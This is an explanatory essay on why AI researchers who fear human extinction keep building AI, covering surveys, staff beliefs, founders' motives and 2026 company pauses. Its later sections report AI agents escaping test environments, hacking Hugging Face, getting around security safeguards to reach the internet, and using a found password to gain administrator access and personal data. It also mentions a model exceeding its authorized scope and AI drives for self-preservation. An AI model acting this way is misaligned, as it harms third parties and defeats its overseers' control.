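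Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the 2023 survey on similar grounds, arguing that asking about the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. A respondent who had never thought about extinction might infer from the question that serious people think it likely. Grace has defended the surveys in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She says people have misunderstood the method, perhaps because the group described it too briefly in 2022, and so underestimate how robust it is.

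### Who answers

The latest survey went to nearly 20,000 people, and nine out of ten did not reply. About 760 respondents put the risk at 10% or more. Nobody knows how the people who didn't reply would have answered. They may have been busy or uninterested in the subject.

For the 2023 survey, Korzekwa and colleagues looked for signs of response bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but worried people within each group may still have been more likely to reply. The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys like this may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

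Survey results can change greatly when respondents are chosen for their interest in the subject. The organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a version of the AI Impacts question, and the median answer was about 50%. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety and existential risk communities gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Both groups had sought out the subject, whereas AI Impacts invites people because they have published on machine learning, so its respondents are a much better guide to the field's views.

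The survey results are a worse guide to opinion at the companies that build the most advanced systems. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its sample probably includes too few of their staff, because these companies publish less and less at the venues where it finds researchers to survey.

### Why 10% may not be enough to change jobs

If a 10% chance counts as substantial, about half the respondents in the latest survey are worried researchers. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly everyone in the field rejects the argument, but it doesn't show that the typical respondent is worried enough to act.

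Part of the reason is that someone can put 10% on a form without much thought and not think about it again for a year. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a discussion of the 2023 results, noted that very few of the respondents had thought at length about AI's long-term impacts.

Whether to quit depends partly on how much quitting would change the risk of extinction, which even a carefully considered estimate of 10% doesn't measure. Suppose Wen thinks that her resignation would lower the risk by one in ten million. She would lose her salary and a job she likes, and her own chance of survival would barely change. If she cared equally about all eight billion people alive, she would count resigning as saving 800 lives on average, and she might well do it. People with the same P(doom) can therefore make different choices because they disagree about how much one person can change the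 risk, or about how much they owe to strangers.

Researchers who worry about AI may also expect it to do a lot of good. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a small online survey of 103 AI researchers, conducted by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. About 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, so at least one respondent in ten must have held both views. Nearly 40% thought development of the most advanced systems should slow down. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently describing the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it.

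When AI Impacts asked researchers in December 2024 what global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Support for a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9%. But 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, so at least a third of them did not choose a slower pace, assuming the two questions reached similar respondents. They might have been thinking of AI's benefits, or of what rivals would do during a slowdown. Support was broader for AI safety research, which 72% wanted more of and which would require less of a capabilities researcher than slowing down.

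Extinction is also only one of the respondents' worries. When asked about scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% thought that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought so of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers could answer in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

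The 3% and the 51% are compatible, because someone can take a risk seriously and still worry more about other things. People asked to name a single concern have to leave out the rest, but when asked for a probability they have to take a position on a risk they might never have mentioned. The 3% is probably closer to the share of researchers who think about extinction at work, and the 51% to the share who will grant the possibility when asked.

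### How many researchers know the argument

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked more closely at the reasons for such answers. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, mostly from an AI safety fellowship program. Field thought that people interested in safety might have been more likely to reply.

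According to the abstract, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though the results table gives 77%. Someone could agree with this and still be fairly indifferent. In the same survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. They may have meant that concern is part of the job, as an engineer should be concerned about a bridge collapsing without expecting it to.

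Many of them did not know basic ideas from AI safety. One important step in the argument that AI might resist human control is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. In Field's survey, 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) A third of the respondents were unfamiliar even with the alignment problem.

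But people can know an idea without knowing its name. Half of the respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, so the 63% can't all be like Ravi.

Field thinks that much of the scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. People who knew more about safety were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn our AIs off if they behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Being worried could also lead people to read about safety, rather than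 the other way around.

Field tested the effect of information more directly by giving each respondent one of four short passages at random. Three warned about advanced technology, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment. The fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Because 87 people reached the last part of the survey, only about 22 read each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result still counts a little against the hope that most researchers would worry if somebody explained the problem to them.

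Some respondents had clearly heard the argument and rejected it, as Maria does. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Another thought the pressing danger was unethical corporations rather than evil AI. Of all respondents, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. Field also asked when we should build AGI, and 23% chose "as fast as possible", 28% "soon", 42% "eventually, but not soon" and 7% "never".

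### What company staff believe

The people whose beliefs matter most to the two explanations work at a handful of companies, and no one seems to have surveyed a representative sample of them. The evidence about their beliefs consists of interviews, testimony and guesses.

Company researchers may be more worried than academics. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI could improve itself in an explosive burst, which is one of the main ways people fear losing control. In Field's earlier survey,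 however, industry respondents were slightly more inclined than academics to think the risks overstated. That comparison is based on 18 people in industry, a category that includes far more than the few companies at the frontier.

An OpenAI employee described a much less worried workforce in an online discussion about AI companies, guessing that most colleagues do not take extinction risk seriously. Another participant called this insane because the heads of the companies keep warning publicly about extinction. The employee replied that it was "pretty normal", because for most people "their job is just a job", and asked whether the average Amazon worker has strong opinions about the future of delivery drones. People avoid work they think is doomed and are drawn to whatever is exciting, but most have no firm beliefs about where their work is leading.

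The employee also described how a company founded by people who feared AI could end up with a workforce that mostly doesn't. On this account, many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and those who do join often leave because the work is so stressful. The company had also roughly doubled in size every year, and at that rate at least half of its staff at any time have been there for less than a year. New arrivals from Google or Amazon bring their old employers' culture with them.

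This is one person's impression, not backed by any count, but it agrees with Coxon's statement that many at OpenAI have not taken the stakes to heart. Similar conclusions from two people who worked there are better evidence than either person's alone, though both would have known some teams much better than others.

Other staff describe widespread fear. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger as writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, which carries a New York Times report, quotes a message that an Anthropic employee wrote in a company chat after Coxon resigned: "It's what we've all been saying." The article draws on interviews with a dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Nine of its sources said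 that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had met to discuss what to do after OpenAI's AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Many of those who met agreed that development was too fast.

Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* reports that employees at several companies, including former colleagues, publicly supported Coxon. Public statements could understate how worried AI workers are. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

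Palisade Research, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, filmed interviews with 22 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It had released 12 of them when SMARTmania published *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Palisade says its sample is not representative, because it approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and safety staff were overrepresented.

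These accounts can mostly be true at the same time. In a company of 5,000 people, 1,000 worried employees could fill dozens of chat channels and give reporters all the interviews they wanted, and each could truthfully say that everyone they talk to is afraid. The other 4,000 would have no reason to contact reporters. An Anthropic employee who writes "we've all" may mean only their research group, and an OpenAI employee who says that most colleagues are unconcerned may be including the sales staff.

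Worry seems to be more common at Anthropic than at OpenAI, judging by Coxon's comparison of the companies and by the signatures on a July 2026 letter asking for a way to slow AI development. Of the 1,134 people who had signed, 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatures are weak evidence of beliefs about extinction, since people could sign for other reasons.

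Seniority may matter as much as the employer. TechSpot reports that Coxon, like Marks, said senior employees were more concerned. Another employee of a leading AI company wrote in an online discussion that people generally become more worried as they learn more about the technology, and that junior staff talk about extinction more openly only because fewer people scrutinize what they say. If so, a survey that counted every employee equally would understate the worry among those with the most influence over research.

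A company might not be cautious even if most of its staff were worried. The essay that prompted the OpenAI employee's remarks describes a hypothetical company that cares only about money. It would regard bankruptcy and the end of the world as equally bad, because it would earn nothing after either. If releasing a system carried a 10% chance of killing everyone and holding it back carried a 20% chance of bankruptcy, the company would release it.

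The essayist suggests several ways the company could get decent people to go along. It could hire people who don't believe in the danger or are too shy to object, and keep those who know most about the danger apart from everyone else. It could also replace objectors one at a time, so that each employee expects to be fired for refusing, without changing anything. Nobody has to plan any of this, since a company that happens to work this way may outcompete one that doesn't. The essayist offers these as possibilities, not as a description of any real company.

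The OpenAI employee confirmed only part of this account. Worried people do choose to leave, but the employee knew of only one who had arguably lost a job for acting on such worries, and the circumstances were complicated. Most of the others left by choice after feeling sidelined or unhappy. *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (Axios, February 2026) reported further departures, some in protest. Each departure makes the remaining staff a little less worried on average, even if nobody who stays has changed their mind.

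## Reasons worried researchers give for building AI

Hubinger and Coxon agree that AI could kill everyone, but Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and Coxon left. Others have joined the company with the same fear. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was moving there after almost seven years at a charitable funder, where he had studied AI risk. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and he thought Anthropic might play an important part in the disaster.

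Worried people who work on AI mostly give some mix of five reasons:

- Someone else will build it if they don't.
- A careful developer at the front is better than a careless one.
- Safety researchers need access to the strongest models.
- AI could save people now alive from disease and old age.
- The work is interesting and pays well.

One way to find out how much of this comes from competition is to ask which reasons would remain if every rival stopped.

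### Someone else will build it

Carlsmith doesn't think better medicine and faster economic growth justify building superintelligence while people understand so little about making it safe. He thinks the only viable justifications depend on the possibility that someone else will build it anyway. He supports coordinated, enforced limits that would keep everyone from building it until the science is far better. If rivals stopped, he would see no justification for Anthropic to continue, as the race explanation predicts.

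Elon Musk gave what sounds like the same reason in June 2025. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) quote him as saying that he had dragged his feet on AI because he didn't want to "make Terminator real", but then realized that it was happening with or without him. He could "either be a spectator or a participant", and he preferred to participate. But if AI will arrive at the same time and in the same form whatever Musk does, his participation helps nobody, and he needs another reason for it. Carlsmith calls it a bad justification to say that other people will build it anyway, "and I want to be part of the action".

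Both men assume that the others will be very hard to stop. David Krueger, one of the researchers who interviewed AI scientists about automating their own work, disputed this in 2026 before the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said that the heads of AI companies are desperate. In his account, they think they are a few years from building something that scares them and want someone to step in and defuse the race, but most of them wrongly believe that nobody can. He proposed controlling computer chips, because no company could keep up anything like the present pace without huge numbers of them and the energy to run them. If he is right, an executive who says "someone else will" can be sincere but mistaken. Chip controls would also restrain developers who aren't worried and would ignore a worried rival's promise to stop.

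### Three companies founded by worried people

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said in *System Two Safety* (Legg, 2023) that he had been thinking about AGI safety for some 20 years. *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* reproduces part of a blog post in which he criticized what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. As he understood it, the institute believed that only a single, centrally coordinated project working toward a provably correct design had any hope of producing safe AGI. Legg thought that was like betting everything on one horse. He wanted a parent organization to fund several promising teams and drop those that made no progress. Once a team made significant progress, the focus would shift to making its design as safe as possible.

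The passage doesn't mention a competitor to beat. Legg's plan assumes that most safety work should wait for a design that is starting to succeed, so it is closer to the argument about access to strong models. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, has said that as superintelligence got close, it might be best to pause and let the world's best mathematicians examine the systems. Pausing would be easier for a company with no close competitors, and an outside observer has guessed that DeepMind hoped to gather the best researchers in one place for this reason.

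The evidence is much more direct for OpenAI, because a lawsuit made its founders' emails public. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". (Google had bought DeepMind the year before.) Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation, and by December they had founded OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects this exchange and later ones.

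Altman planned safeguards from the start. In an email of 20 November 2015, which OpenAI has since published, he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the company released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. But the founders' most frequent worry in their emails about DeepMind was that it would end up in control. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later he explained that he and his partners had created OpenAI to keep any one company or person from controlling AI. They saw losing to DeepMind as a catastrophe in itself, so preventing it could justify building a technology they feared.

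Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two more of the founders, later applied the same reasoning to Musk. They told him in a message that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", so OpenAI shouldn't have a structure that would let Musk become a dictator either (*OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*).

OpenAI's founders believed that they couldn't prevent a race to build AI, and they joined it by founding a new competitor to DeepMind. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make massive counteroffers to everyone on the team, and he asked to raise their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. By February, less than three months later, the founding team's salary had gone from $175,000 to $275,000. Musk wanted to go higher because otherwise they would "get whipped by Deepmind".

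Several OpenAI researchers then left to found Anthropic in 2021 and presented it as a more cautious company. According to Carlsmith, there is some evidence that early investors thought Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier of AI, and the company took costly steps to hold back, but it later moved to the frontier anyway. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". Altman told Musk something similar in 2015, but Amodei wrote this years after founding Anthropic, so it is weaker evidence of his motives at the time.

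### A careful developer at the front

Even if AI is coming anyway, it may matter who builds it first. In November 2025 Carlsmith wrote that he feels worse when he imagines today's industry without Anthropic. He thinks a frontier company can do good in ways outsiders can't easily match, such as studying dangerous behavior in the most advanced models, publishing what it finds, showing other companies what good practice looks like and supporting regulation with the authority of an industry leader. He weighs this against the harm Anthropic does by intensifying the race and bringing dangerous AI closer. He concludes in the company's favor but is less sure than he would like to be. He is also wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing good when doing so would cripple its business.

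Like the belief that someone else will build AI anyway, this reason would lose its force if every rival stopped, but it would get stronger if only the careful ones did. It has also tended to produce more rivals, since people who distrusted Google founded OpenAI, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic to be more careful. Employees at each company can believe that theirs ought to win, but at most one group can be right.

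### Access to the strongest models

NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that Coxon, who left Anthropic, told a Stanford audience he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, and that he hadn't ruled out returning to an AI lab. People inside the companies see things that outsiders can't. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that the big labs work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future models months in advance. Carlsmith had spent much of the previous year writing about how to solve alignment, and wanted to see what his plan would look like in practice.

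A researcher who says she needs access to AI models may mean that someone should study them because companies are building them. If the companies stopped building new models, she could still study the existing ones and would have more time to do so.

But she may mean that people have to build dangerous AI before they can learn to make it safe. NDTV compares this view to spaceflight, because engineers can study a spacecraft on the ground but can't really test it without going to space. OpenAI applies the view by releasing each model, learning from its problems and fixing them in the next. She would still build AI without rivals, though she might be glad to go more slowly.

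### Help for people now alive

Jaime Sevilla directs Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress. In 2025 he wrote on social media, "I selfishly care about me, my friends and family benefitting from AI." He said it might matter a lot to some of his older relatives whether AI brought explosive economic growth in 10 years or in 20. He said he wouldn't endanger his family and the rest of the present generation for a small decrease in the chance of AI going extremely badly in the long run, but added that this shouldn't be his decision alone.

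Sevilla put the chance that AI turns out badly for humans overall at 15%. He worried more about concentrated power and a gradual loss of human influence than about a violent takeover, and on balance he favored faster development. His institute doesn't build frontier models, but a builder could reason the same way.

A rough calculation shows how concern for people alive today can favor speed. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose advanced AI, if it went well, would end nearly all these deaths as soon as it arrived. Someone who cared only about people now alive would accept a year's delay only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Someone who also cared about future generations would accept much longer delays for the same reduction in risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

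But even someone who counts only the living might want to wait. If a ten-year delay would cut the risk of extinction from 25% to 10%, about 7.5% of people now alive would die during the delay, but it would save about 15%. Carlsmith thinks even entirely selfish people would probably do better to delay superintelligence by at least a few years while researchers learn to make it safer. He and Sevilla disagree partly about whom to count, but much also depends on how fast a delay would reduce the danger.

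This reason does not depend on competition. If every other company stopped, nobody else would be working on the AI that might help Sevilla's relatives, so a builder who shared his view would have more reason to continue.

### Interesting work that pays well

Musk also said in June 2025 that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." This kind of curiosity is a reason to build AI even without competitors.

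Few people say publicly that they build AI for the money, but Coxon came close when the political scientist Robert Reich asked him at Stanford why he had kept his OpenAI shares. "I like money, bro," he said. "I agree, it's blood money." He hasn't disclosed the size of his stake. He was explaining why he kept the shares, not why he took the job.

High pay in AI comes partly from competition. In February 2016 Brockman told Musk that Google was paying one researcher $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year, and OpenAI had to decide how much to offer that researcher. If companies stopped competing for staff, salaries would probably fall, but a single company with no rivals could still make its employees rich.

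Some researchers also want a secure place in the future they are helping to create. The journalist Jasmine Sun interviewed researchers at the leading companies off the record. According to Qureshi, one motive she found was fear of ending up in a "permanent underclass" once AI can do most jobs. Almost all the researchers told her they had no idea what advice to give an ordinary 17-year-old. The fear would go away if nobody built such AI, but it doesn't depend on competition between companies, since a single company building it would be enough. The competition is among workers, who each want to be on the side that owns the machines.

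Neither the race explanation nor the indifference explanation fully accounts for these motives. An engineer might lie awake worrying about extinction but keep building AI because her father is ill and it might help cure him. She isn't trying to beat anyone, so she wouldn't stop just because rivals promised to. The indifference explanation can include her because she doesn't act on her fear, but it would be odd to call her indifferent.

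### Whether these are the real reasons

Yudkowsky and Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against building superintelligence at all, accept that game theory is part of the explanation. An OpenAI researcher may think that the world will probably end whether or not she works there, and that by staying she at least gets a large salary, respect and perhaps power if her company wins. But they don't think this reasoning explains most of what people at AI companies do.

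Yudkowsky and Soares point out that inventors have often harmed themselves accidentally. Thomas Midgley, for example, poisoned himself with the lead he insisted was safe. But Midgley had convinced himself that there was no danger, while many heads of AI companies admit that there is. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that these executives proceed anyway because people in the field have got used to extreme risks. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years. Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophe for civilization is at least 10,000 times as high, and he presented it as a 75% to 90% chance that everything goes fine.

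Yudkowsky and Soares also think that founders tend to be optimists who underestimate hard problems, and that many people accept the argument about extinction without feeling it. Altman once said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but in the meantime there would be great companies. They hear no grief or horror in that remark and doubt he was picturing his friends dead. If they are right about these habits, most of the habits would persist even if rivals promised to stop.

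The evidence for this is thin, as Yudkowsky and Soares partly acknowledge by calling some of it a guess, although they did talk to many of the founders before the companies existed. A calm manner, in particular, is very weak evidence that a researcher doubts the danger. A DeepMind researcher argued in an online discussion that anyone who felt the full emotional weight of each advance in AI would soon burn out, so most of the people who remain don't feel it.

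Yudkowsky and Soares are also suspicious of researchers who now say they must build AI before China does, because people didn't give that reason when OpenAI began. The emails support this only in part. The founders did want to beat a rival, but the rival was Google, so fear of losing to someone else was not an excuse invented later. But the rival has changed while the conclusion has stayed the same, which is what one would expect if people already wanted to build AI and looked for a reason afterwards.

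Yudkowsky and Soares add that anyone who dreaded both outcomes would at least propose a treaty. In June 2015, Altman was preparing a letter about regulation, but he told Musk they should start the new lab before releasing the letter.

Krueger also gave the Canadian committee several motives, including the belief that someone else will build AI, the desire to make "tons of money", and the wish of some people in the industry to see AI replace humanity as the next step in evolution. He rejected the idea that company heads warn about extinction as a publicity stunt, since researchers were expressing these concerns long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

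### Who is left to do the work

If worried people tend to stay away from AI companies, as one OpenAI employee described, the staff can underestimate the danger even when everyone is honest and careful and no employer screens for opinions. Suppose that 1,000 engineers each estimate the chance that AI causes extinction, and their answers are spread evenly from 0% to 40%, with an average of 20%. Those with estimates below 20% join AI companies, and the others do other work. The companies' employees then average 10%, and the people who stayed away average 30%. If the errors of all 1,000 engineers cancel out, the right answer is 20%, so the employees underestimate the risk by 10 percentage points and the others overestimate it by the same amount.

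Some worried staff also leave. Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI over safety in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who led safety research at Anthropic, left in 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". Sun says "doomer" has become an insult in Silicon Valley for people who want to slow AI down, and that it steers impressionable young researchers away from careful work. Qureshi adds that this seems to discourage technical safety research less than other kinds of caution, partly because pioneers such as Hinton have spoken up.

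Founders may go through an even stricter filter. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that in 2015 anyone who seriously predicted the end of the world got puzzled looks instead of support. They say the people who really understood the danger didn't start AI companies, and that the people who started them had found a way to convince themselves it would be all right.

Selection doesn't keep all of the more worried researchers out of AI companies, though. Carlsmith says he is substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic, including its leaders, and he joined anyway. People like him stay because they think their work helps, whatever they think of the company.

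People may also change their minds to suit their interests after they join. Altman saw this problem in 2015, when he proposed paying OpenAI's researchers partly in shares of unrelated startups so that their wealth wouldn't depend on what they built. Carlsmith accepted equity in Anthropic but said he would keep his finances in a state where he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value. In the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why he felt comfortable taking equity. Carlsmith's job was to help decide how Anthropic's AI should behave, and the reader thought someone in that position shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by concluding that further training was unsafe.

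### The builders' reply

An argument for building AI can be right even if the person making it benefits from it. The DeepMind researcher who wrote about burnout said that many safety staff at the leading companies joined the field because of arguments about AI risk, and often complain when their team's work isn't focused on it enough. Some will give up credit for their work if they think doing so reduces the danger. The researcher would be "completely shocked" if half of these colleagues were not highly motivated by reducing the risk, but thought it reasonable to be more skeptical of senior leaders, who have messier incentives.

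Carlsmith writes in his essay that a wiser and better coordinated world wouldn't allow any company to do what Anthropic is doing. One reader thought the essay was a complete argument against working at Anthropic that somehow reached the opposite conclusion. But Carlsmith can consistently believe that a wiser world would forbid Anthropic's work and that, in the world as it is, he can do more good inside the company than outside it.

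People who make AI more capable are harder to defend. An Anthropic employee who does capabilities work wrote in another online discussion that this work reduces existential risk on balance, but put the chance that it is "a horrible mistake and immensely harmful for the world" at around 25%. The employee thought most people at AI companies fall between ordinary people with a vague story about doing good and deeply principled people trying their best.

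Critics answered that good intentions don't remove responsibility, and that someone who works hard for a company that turns out to have swindled its customers still has a duty to help clean up. They also said that people in AI have less excuse than most, because they have usually heard the arguments and their own chief executives admit the danger.

If the employee's odds are right, the work has a 75% chance of doing good and a 25% chance of doing harm, so it is worth doing only if the harm would be less than three times as large as the good. The word "immensely" makes that doubtful, unless the good would be immense too, which it could be if Anthropic's lead prevents a catastrophe that a more careless company would have caused. The employee thinks capabilities work at other AI companies is probably quite bad for the world, so the case for doing it at Anthropic depends on those companies continuing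 to do it.

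## What AI companies did in 2026 when they could slow down

People who say that only competition keeps them building AI are predicting that they would slow down if they could. AI companies had several chances to slow down in 2026.

If competition keeps a company from slowing down, we would expect its leaders to make their restraint depend on what rivals do, keep any pause of their own short, and work hard for an agreement that binds everyone. If its leaders are indifferent to human extinction, we would expect them to slow down only after a visible accident or under outside pressure, and to sacrifice little to reach agreements.

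Worried and indifferent leaders might both pause after an accident, because an accident would also alarm people who were already worried. Suppose that after their AI attacked another company, worried leaders would pause 80% of the time, and indifferent leaders would pause 60% of the time to avoid lawsuits and reassure customers. If leaders pause after such an attack, the odds that they are worried should rise by a factor of only 80/60, or about 1.3. If worried leaders would pause 10% of the time without an accident and indifferent ones 2%, a pause without an accident should raise the odds fivefold. These numbers are invented, but they show why a delay that Anthropic announced in November is stronger evidence of worry than the pauses that followed accidents in the summer.

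### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development that had applied regardless of what its competitors did. In June it pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* in the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches. In October it filed a prospectus, the document that a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. After reading it, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would accept outside evaluators even if no other company did, but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

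The race explanation predicts conditional promises like these, but they are easy to make. Tech Trenches called the June pledge one "that never has to be kept", because some rival would always refuse. A chief executive could make such a pledge whether they wanted to stop or never intended to, but one who wanted to stop should work harder to get rivals to agree.

Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons for the change in February. An unconditional promise to pause is more likely to cost a company money as its models get closer to the point where it would have to pause, and future shareholders might not like that. Anthropic warned them in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

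Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic's core business plan relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A month later, Amodei asked Congress for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company trapped in a race might well do both, but so might one that wanted credit for caution without giving anything up.

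### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI paused parts of its work on frontier models in August, after its agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. In September an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

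Anthropic also had accidents during safety tests. Its prospectus described four models that had reached real computer systems because an outside testing partner had left their internet access on. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), one model that was trying to complete an impossible task found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another organization's system, and obtained personal data. In August Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

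All these pauses came after something had visibly gone wrong, as the indifference explanation predicts. Even a company that cared only about profit would have had good reason to pause. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the company could face lawsuits over harm its models cause, and that a serious incident at any AI company could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 2026). A company whose models can get out of their test environments also has a security problem to fix, whatever its leaders think about extinction.

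OpenAI's account of the September pause seems to fit the race explanation better. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, the company wrote that it had paused "at a real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. It gave no figure for the cost. Even if the pause did hurt OpenAI's competitive position, competition did not prevent it.

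Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. This case is weak evidence for or against either explanation. Businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, so a company unconcerned about extinction might have shelved it too.

Holding back a release is also different from holding back research. Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose not to deploy what they developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that withholds a model from customers can still use it to build the next one. Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from February to June, and Amodei wrote in October that this had probably used up a significant part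 of a lead of several months. That was a considerable sacrifice for a company in a race, but it hurt sales more than research.

In late November, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios column.

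### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), used a phrase from the letter that AI workers had signed in July. His reasons were that AI had begun to help build its own successors and that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The attack on Hugging Face had also persuaded him that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

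Amodei proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first. First, outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian countries.

This is roughly what the race explanation predicts. Letting evaluators in slows a company down much less than limiting its research does, and it would help rivals trust a later agreement. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". But he gave a reason other than competition for rejecting earlier calls to pause. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then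 too weak to teach researchers much about the dangerous ones. If he already held that view in 2023, a promise from every rival to pause would not have changed his mind.

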